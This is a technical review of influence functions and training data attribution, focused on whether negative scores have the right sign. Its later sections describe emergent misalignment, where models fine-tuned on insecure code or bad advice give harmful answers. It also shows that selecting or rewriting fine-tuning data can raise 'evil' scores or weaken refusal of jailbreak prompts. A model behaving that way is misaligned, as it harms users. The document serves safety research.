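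Suppose a training set has 100 proponents with a true effect of $+0.05$, 100 opponents with a true effect of $-0.05$, and 800 images with no effect. A method scores the proponents correctly, but it gives every opponent a score of zero and gives $-0.05$ to 100 of the images with no effect. The correlation between its scores and the true effects is 0.5, which corresponds to an LDS of about 0.48.

That would be an excellent result compared with the experiments described so far, where plain influence functions scored 0.10 on MNIST and D-TRAK reached 0.27 on photographs of cars and horses. Yet every image at the negative end of this method's ranking is misplaced. A second method that found all the opponents and none of the proponents would get the same LDS.

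Randomness in training also limits the LDS. In this example, the real effects make the output vary between subsets with a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the standard deviation between runs on the same subset is 0.5, even perfect scores reach a correlation of only about 0.58 with one run per subset, and about 0.91 with ten. A low LDS can therefore come from noisy retraining or poor scores.

Researchers could test negative scores directly by removing the examples with the most negative scores, retraining several times, and comparing the rise in the query's log-probability with the predicted rise and with the effect of removing random examples. *Datamodels* came closest to this test, but its correlation of 0.98 covered other sets of images as well as the most negative ones, and its weights did not come from an influence formula.

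### Fine-tuned language models

Retraining a large language model many times takes too much computation, so researchers have often just assumed which examples ought to be influential. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on datasets with known groups of examples. They used LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model. They tested three influence methods against RepSim, which ignores the loss and compares the model's internal representations of the query and the training example.

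In one test, the fine-tuning data for Llama 2 contained 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones. When the model gave a harmful answer, each method should have ranked a harmful training example as the most influential. RepSim did so 97.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% for DataInf (an influence method designed for LoRA), 0.3% for LiSSA and 0.1% for plain gradient products.

Choosing at random would give 8%, so a rate of 0.1% suggests a systematic error, perhaps because a few harmless examples with large gradients topped almost every list. The influence methods did better on Mistral, at 10% to 21%. When half of the examples were harmful, all the methods found a harmful one at least 82% of the time on both models.

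In another test, Li and colleagues checked whether the most influential example belonged to the query's class. On Llama 2, the influence methods succeeded for 27% to 33% of the queries about the emotion in a sentence, against 88.5% for RepSim. For arithmetic word problems, the influence methods reached 98% or 99%. The researchers also fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected. For emotions and grammar exercises, the models trained on RepSim's selections were more accurate. For arithmetic, all the selections worked about as well as the full dataset.

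This retraining tests only the most influential examples, and the other results depend on the assumption that these should share the query's class. That assumption could penalise a correct method. Li and colleagues write that a larger absolute value marks a more influential example. If they ranked examples that way, a sentence that resembled the query but had a different emotion label would count as an error, even if its negative score was right.

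They offer two explanations that bear on the sign. The first is that in a model with many parameters, damping makes the inverse Hessian almost a multiple of the identity matrix, so the score would be little more than a gradient product. They support this with a theorem for Hessians with curvature in only a few directions. But training gradients tend to lie in exactly those directions, so the inverse Hessian can still matter there even if it is close to a multiple of the identity elsewhere. In the earlier example, it reversed a sign with only two parameters.

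Their other explanation is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and fine-tuning on harmful data both moved Llama 2's parameters by a distance of 0.13. Only the harmful data made it comply with dangerous requests, about 91% of the time.

These distances do not show that the two changes were alike. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, which is the distance that two moves of 0.13 at right angles would produce. Direction matters because an influence score multiplies the change by the query's gradient. Two changes of equal size can therefore have opposite effects on how likely the query's answer is.

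### Grammar and facts in pretraining

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to test influence functions on pretraining data. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every sentence that contained it. They then trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data. If only the model trained on the full data learned the property, it must have learned it from the removed sentences, and a good influence method should rank those sentences high.

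The researchers trained GPT-2 models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens and tested four constructions. One was the negative polarity item, a word such as "anymore" that normally needs a negation. English speakers accept "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore". The largest model preferred the correct sentence in 86% of such pairs. After they filtered the data, the figure fell to 54%, about chance.

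For each query that only the full model got right, they looked at the ten highest-ranked training sentences.

- For quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars", up to 86% of these sentences contained the construction.
- For negative polarity items and for questions such as "Which girls ran?", it was up to 51%.
- For reflexives such as "himself", it was 30% at most. A simple word-matching search found the right sentences every time.
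- For facts such as which country Warsaw is the capital of, at most 35% of the sentences mentioned both the subject and the answer.

K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, did best on all four constructions, and plain gradient similarity did worst overall. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself".

The ranking used each training sentence's influence on the correct version of the query minus its influence on the incorrect version. A sentence can therefore rank high because it opposes the incorrect version. If it scores $+0.01$ for "I'm not playing anymore" and $-0.04$ for "I'm playing anymore", its difference is $+0.05$. For negative polarity items and reflexives, ranking by the correct version alone was not enough to find the relevant sentences. This could mean that negative scores carried useful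 information, or that subtracting the second score removed the influence of words that both versions share.

Sindlinger and colleagues originally wanted the difference to be clearly positive for sentences with the construction and no higher than zero for the others. Because any fixed threshold would have needed its own justification, they checked only whether the difference was larger on average for sentences with the construction, which doesn't depend on whether it is positive or negative.

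The most direct evidence about opponents was a side effect of the filtering, which corrected some facts that the full model got wrong. For example, the researchers describe how removing sentences about Warsaw can eliminate "Warsaw" as a competing answer to questions about other capitals, so that the model answers "Prague" for the Czech Republic. The sentences about Warsaw would then be opponents of "Prague", and retraining without them would have the predicted effect. This is the same competition between continuations as in the invented example with Canberra and Sydney.

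Sindlinger and colleagues did not report whether those sentences had negative influence scores for "Prague". Checking this would provide the test missing elsewhere, because retraining has already shown which answers improved. The test would need more than one run per condition, because they trained each model with a single random seed and some of the improvements could be chance.

### Methods that agree on the extremes but not on the sign

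Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods with one another instead of with retraining results. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets and scored 1,000 training documents for each of the 35 resulting models. The rank correlation between influence function scores and gradient-similarity scores was negligible.

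However, the methods did much better when Schoenegger and Roth took pairs of documents and used the difference between one method's scores to predict which document another method would rank higher. Influence functions and gradient similarity predicted each other well on this test. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents even when their full rankings do not match.

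The design of the test suggests a more specific explanation. For each query, Schoenegger and Roth fitted a weight that multiplies the difference in scores, and this weight can be negative. If one method ranked the documents in exactly the opposite order to the other, the fitted weight would reverse the ranking and the prediction would be perfect.

Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A prediction with one fitted weight is right for about $(1+|\tau|)/2$ of the pairs. For influence functions and a gradient method adjusted for the Adam optimiser, this accuracy was 0.56 on general instruction data and 0.67 to 0.76 on the other datasets. The higher range corresponds to an average $|\tau|$ of about 0.34 to 0.52.

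If the average of $\tau$ itself is close to zero, it must be positive for some queries and negative for others. The two methods would then place the same documents at the extremes, but for many queries one method's strongest opponents would be the other's strongest proponents. This is an inference from averages, and Schoenegger and Roth do not report how often $\tau$ was negative. They also did not retrain without the documents at either extreme, so their results cannot show which method has the right sign.

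## Harmful fine-tuning data: removing the examples with the lowest scores

Fine-tuning a language model on a few thousand examples takes little enough compute to repeat many times, so researchers can remove the examples at one end of a ranking and retrain. Several of these tests use data that makes a model misbehave.

### Misbehaviour as the query

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Other researchers produced the same effect, called emergent misalignment, with wrong medical advice and other narrow datasets. Harmless versions of the same datasets did not have a comparable effect, so extra training alone does not explain it. One proposed explanation is that models learn to imitate malicious characters before fine-tuning, and that strengthening this tendency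 lowers the loss on all the bad examples but also changes the model's answers to unrelated questions.

Here the query is the misbehaviour. A positive score means that an example is estimated to make harmful answers more likely, and a negative score means the opposite. Removing the examples with the lowest scores should therefore make the model more likely to give harmful answers.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OLMo 3 7B, using three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers and education, with 5,900 training examples each. After fine-tuning, the model answered 44 questions ten times each, such as what to do about a pan of burning oil. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 9, and any answer below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, the model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time.

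To build the query, they weighted each answer's gradient by how far its grade was from the question's average. If a question has two answers, graded 1 and 7, their weights are equal in size and opposite in sign. A training example that makes both answers more likely by the same amount gets a score of zero, and one that favours the answer graded 7 gets a negative score.

They then removed a fifth of the data and retrained, 12 times for each condition. These are the approximate results for career advice.

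| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All examples | 45% |
| Random fifth removed | 45% |
| Highest-scoring fifth removed | 40% |
| Lowest-scoring fifth removed | almost 55% |

Removing examples from either end of the ranking moved the rate in the predicted direction, and removing the lowest-scoring examples moved it about twice as far. Repeating some of the remaining examples to give every model the same number of training steps made almost no difference. Selecting examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, worked less well. Removing the fifth of the examples that it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

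Removing the lowest-scored examples tests the low end of a ranking more directly than the correlations in the earlier retraining studies do. But like any group test, it cannot show that the score of any particular example among the 1,180 removed has the right sign.

### Bad advice that lowers the misalignment rate

All the removed examples contained bad advice, and a model trained only on such examples still becomes misaligned. When Paulo and colleagues trained on only 5% of the data, the misalignment rate was about 20% for a low-scoring selection and up to 60% for a high-scoring one. The low-scoring examples therefore raise the rate when used alone but lower it when mixed with the rest of the data.

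The same can happen with a coin model. Suppose it gives heads a 5% probability before training. Training only on a set of flips that are 20% heads will raise this probability. But if the other training flips are about half heads, adding that set will make the final probability lower than training without the set would.

This also gives a rough estimate of the effect of removal. Take 1,000 flips with 450 heads. Removing 200 flips that are 20% heads leaves 410 heads out of 800, or 51%. Removing 200 flips that are 60% heads leaves 330 out of 800, or 41%. The actual rates after removal were almost 55% and about 40%. The most extreme fifth of the data is likely to be less extreme than the most extreme twentieth, so simple averaging should predict smaller changes than these, but the actual rise after removing the low-scoring examples was larger.

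Paulo and colleagues report the ranks of the examples but not the signs of their scores, so it is unclear how many of the lowest scores were negative. The formula suggests that many were, because the scores sum to zero in a fully trained model without a penalty on its parameters. This holds even if every example is bad, in which case the negative scores belong to examples that promote misbehaviour less than the rest of the data does. One pass through the data with a small penalty only approximates these conditions, and the scores that Paulo and colleagues computed from gradient cosines, which worked almost as well as EK-FAC, need not sum to zero.

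In another experiment, half the training data was good advice. Of the 20% of examples with the lowest EK-FAC scores, 96% were good advice, and a model trained only on that 20% did not become misaligned. WildGuard separated good from bad advice almost perfectly, but removing the examples with the highest EK-FAC scores reduced misalignment slightly more than filtering with WildGuard did. This suggests that the scores also distinguish bad examples that cause more misalignment from those that cause less.

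The scores also seem to track misalignment in the middle of the ranking. Paulo and colleagues divided the bad advice into ten equal groups by score and trained a model on each. Misalignment generally rose with the group's score, though not at every step. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the lowest group produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points lower, and the highest group about 20 points higher.

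### Two examples that do the same job

The effect of removing a group of examples may not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. The simplest reason is redundancy. If two examples teach the same thing, the model can still learn it when either one is removed, but may not when both are.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, which measures how reliably it tells people with chest pain to call a doctor. Two identical training examples each have a loss of $(1-w)^2/2$, and a penalty of $0.05w^2$ pulls $w$ towards zero. With $n$ copies of the example, the best value is

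$$w = \frac{n}{n+0.1}.$$

This gives 0.952 for two copies, 0.909 for one and 0 for none. Suppose the log-probability of a harmful answer falls by 1 when $w$ rises by 1. Removing one copy raises the log-probability by 0.043, which makes the answer about 4% more likely. Removing both raises it by 0.952, which makes the answer 2.6 times as likely.

The two separate effects add up to 0.087, about one eleventh of the real effect of removing both. The influence formula underestimates the effect even more because it measures the slope at $n = 2$. It gives each example a score of $-0.023$, which predicts an effect of 0.045 for removing both. Removing either example alone has little effect, but together they are the only thing that prevents the harmful answer.

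The sum of the separate effects can also be too large. If the model needed both examples to learn to recommend a doctor, removing either one would eliminate the habit, so the sum would be twice the effect of removing both.

Removing the highest-scoring fifth of the career advice lowered misalignment by only five points, possibly because the examples are redundant. If many of them reinforce the same persona, those that remain can largely replace the ones removed. Paulo and colleagues caution that their scores cannot be used to determine how different types of example interact.

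Dataset size mattered little above a certain point. A random 5% of the data produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset, but 1% was not enough. One percent is only 59 examples, or about four training steps, so training ended before the learning rate reached its full value at step ten. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to match the usual number of steps, the highest-scoring 1% produced most of the misalignment and the lowest-scoring 1% produced barely any.

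### What the extreme examples have in common

Paulo and colleagues print ten examples from each end of the career ranking. Neither list is worded like the questions about burning oil or chest pain. The lists also share some bad advice. Several of the highest-scoring answers and two of the lowest-scoring ones tell people to avoid formal education.

The high-scoring answers tend to be more absurd. One tells a mobile developer to wait for NASA to invite them to become a lead scientist, and another recommends explaining a career gap as undercover work for an intelligence agency. Many low-scoring answers are merely unhelpful. One suggests a free introduction for beginners to a software engineer with 14 years of experience who asked for advanced courses in project management. But another low-scoring answer is plainly wrong, telling a nurse that their experience will be of little use in customer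 success management.

These differences could be misleading with only ten examples on each side, so Paulo and colleagues tested them on the full dataset. They asked a language model to grade each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence. However, choosing training data by these grades changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence did. The researchers cannot convincingly explain what makes an example influential.

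The examples with the most extreme scores were not simply the ones the model fitted worst, though in classifiers they often are. Ranking the data by training loss or length did little to predict the effect of removing examples.

The low-scoring examples also seem to teach the narrow task less well. A model trained only on the lowest-scoring fifth gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on the full dataset. Part of the difference in general misbehaviour may therefore come from how strongly each model learned to give bad advice.

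### Rankings that change with the model

What makes an example influential may also depend on the model. Paulo and colleagues scored the same data with ten models from the Qwen and Llama families. For every model, removing the highest-scoring fifth gave a lower misalignment rate than removing the lowest-scoring fifth, but the models disagreed about which examples scored highest and lowest.

For advice about cars, the rank correlation between two models' scores was usually between 0.3 and 0.6. For careers and education it was sometimes negative, so examples that scored low with one model tended to score high with the other. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds had correlations between 0.75 and 0.85, so random variation between runs explains only part of the disagreement between models.

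Retraining gave a similar result. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually produced a smaller gap between removing the highest-scoring examples and removing the lowest-scoring ones than filtering with OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family were not clearly better substitutes. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, filtering with the 14-billion-parameter version's scores produced only half the gap that its own scores did.

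### Removing harmless examples

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, ran similar tests on Qwen2.5-7B with four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and maths solutions with mistakes. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. A judge model rated the fine-tuned model's answers for "evil" from 0 to 100.

Their concern was that an ordinary query picks up the wording of a particular answer. In one case, a fine-tuned model was asked about revenge and recommended buying a weapon, with remarks about identity checks and privacy. The topics that ordinary influence functions ranked highest included legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Kowal and colleagues therefore replaced the query with a concept. They took a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations that corresponds to "evil" and measured how strongly the activations $a(x)$ point along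 it:

$$f_v(x) = v^\top a(x).$$

The gradient of $f_v$ then replaces the query's gradient in the influence formula. With this change, the top topics included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Removing increasing shares of the data from the top of the ranking ("remove most") and retraining substantially lowered the evil score in every setting. Removing increasing shares from the bottom ("remove least"), so that training used only the highest-scoring examples, consistently raised it. On insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score near 1, and training on the high-scoring subset gave one about ten times as high. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

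The paper does not report the signs of the lowest scores, and the rise after "remove least" does not show that they were negative. If the lowest-scoring fifth of a dataset is all harmless, removing it raises the share of bad examples from 50% to 62.5%, which could make the model worse whatever scores the removed examples had. Some harmless answers probably have clearly negative scores, because they teach the model something that conflicts with the bad examples. Others are close to what the model would have said anyway, so their gradients should be small and their scores near zero.

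The published formula does not settle what the sign of a score means either. It leaves out the minus sign in the paper's ordinary influence formula, and taken literally it would give a negative score to an example that strengthens the concept. This affects only how to read the sign, because the retraining results show that the top-ranked examples did promote evil answers.

A score of zero is easier to interpret in one of the faster methods that Kowal and colleagues tested. This method compares the activations for a training answer with those for the answer the model would have given to the same prompt, and measures the difference along $v$. A negative score means the training answer is less "evil" than the model's own. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence, but the method became less reliable when the fine-tuning data was far from the test questions,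 as with the maths mistakes.

The lowest-scoring examples can also be useful as a training set. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on the full dataset raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. That ranking came from the simplest method, which takes the product of $v$ and each example's activations without computing gradients.

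### Flipped labels in language tasks

Removing the lowest-scoring training examples is supposed to improve a model when the query is a correct answer. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested this on eight language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. They flipped 20% of the training labels, scored every example against a validation set, removed the lowest-scoring 30% and retrained, using ten random seeds. A negative score here means the example is estimated to make correct answers less likely.

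The cutoff was a fixed share of the data, not a score of zero. Since only 20% of the labels were wrong, at least a third of the removed examples had correct labels, and some of them may have had positive scores.

On Mistral 7B, the results depended heavily on which layers the gradients came from. Early and middle attention layers worked best, giving accuracy 10% to 15% higher after removal than the worst layers did. The final classification layer was generally the worst. This is a reason for caution about the studies of photographs that examined only the final layer, though those used different networks and data.

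On Llama-3.2 1B, no influence method beat removing 30% of the examples at random. The mislabelled examples were concentrated at both ends of the ranking, so removing the lowest-scoring examples left many of them in place. Mislabelled examples tend to have large residuals, as the mislabelled digits did, and large residuals push scores away from zero in either direction. Whether such an example ranks near the bottom depends on its similarity to the queries, which can change sign from one query or layer to another.

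Averaging can make this worse, because a few very large scores can outweigh many small ones. Vitel and Chhabra therefore tried a voting rule. For each validation example and layer, the training example with the lowest score receives $k$ votes, the next receives $k-1$, and so on down to zero. They removed the examples with the most votes. On Mistral, voting improved two of the three main scoring methods. The rule uses only the order of the scores, so it too can remove examples with positive scores.

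### Deleting, doubling and rewriting the same examples

In these experiments, researchers removed a fifth or more of the data. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) intervened on a much smaller share of a broader dataset. For each of four models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, they selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring of 64,000 general instruction examples, or 2.5% at each end.

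Their main query was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. Abstaining is desirable, so a negative score marks an example estimated to make the model abstain less. One low-scoring example asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and its answer compares the two. The questions in the query resemble this one, but their answers say that the model cannot tell.

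Luo and colleagues confirmed the resemblance by finding a direction in the model's activations that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. The highest- and lowest-ranked examples both lay further towards "unanswerable" than the training data as a whole.

If the scores were right, deleting the lowest-scoring examples should have increased abstention, and doubling their weight should have reduced it. Neither intervention worked reliably, and both sometimes had the opposite effect. Changing the weight or the number of examples did not produce a consistent trend.

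They then kept the questions in the 1,600 lowest-scoring examples but replaced the answers with abstentions. This raised the share of unanswerable questions on which the 7-billion-parameter model abstained from 47% to 63%, while rewriting random examples in the same way raised it only to 50%. The model also abstained unnecessarily more often, and the share of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions fell from 77% to 68%.

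The same contrast appeared when the query concerned refusing harmful requests. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's score on harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark, where higher is safer. The score was 0.792 without any intervention.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Lowest scores | Highest scores | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.784 | 0.779 | 0.793 |
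| Rewrite the answer as a refusal | 0.831 | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite the answer as compliance | 0.471 | 0.334 | 0.346 |

Deleting the lowest-scoring examples had the same result as deleting the highest-scoring ones or doubling the weight of the lowest. Rewriting examples had much larger effects, but the ranking was not always needed here either, since rewriting random examples as compliance did nearly as much damage as rewriting the highest-scoring ones. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

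Of these groups, only Luo and colleagues have results showing that the lowest scores were truly negative. They recomputed the scores for the abstention query after changing only the answers, holding the model, the query gradient and the Hessian fixed. The lowest-scoring group went from negative to positive. This is expected from the formula for classifiers, because the question largely determines the similarity and the answer determines the residuals, so a new answer can reverse the sign without changing what the example is about.

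The scores therefore did not predict the effect of deleting these examples, even though the scores were truly negative and the examples looked like plausible opponents. One possible reason is that the 62,400 remaining examples may well include others that teach the model to answer such questions. Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, removed a much larger share of a narrow dataset. Another possible reason is that the scores describe the model at the end of training, but deletion changes the whole run.

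The success of rewriting is only weak evidence that the signs are right. On the smallest model, Luo and colleagues also chose examples by the absolute size of their scores. Rewriting these worked about as well as rewriting examples chosen by signed score, and better than rewriting examples chosen by most other methods. Influence functions found examples whose subject mattered to the query, whichever end of the ranking they came from.

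Some examples also scored among the lowest for one of the four models and among the highest for another. The two OLMo2 models shared 49.5% of their lowest-scoring examples, compared with 2.5% expected by chance, but 14% of the lowest-scoring examples for Gemma3-4B were among the highest-scoring for OLMo2-7B. Deleting Gemma3-4B's 1,600 lowest-scoring examples from OLMo2-7B's training data would therefore remove about 224 examples that, according to OLMo2-7B's scores, are among those that most strongly promote abstention.
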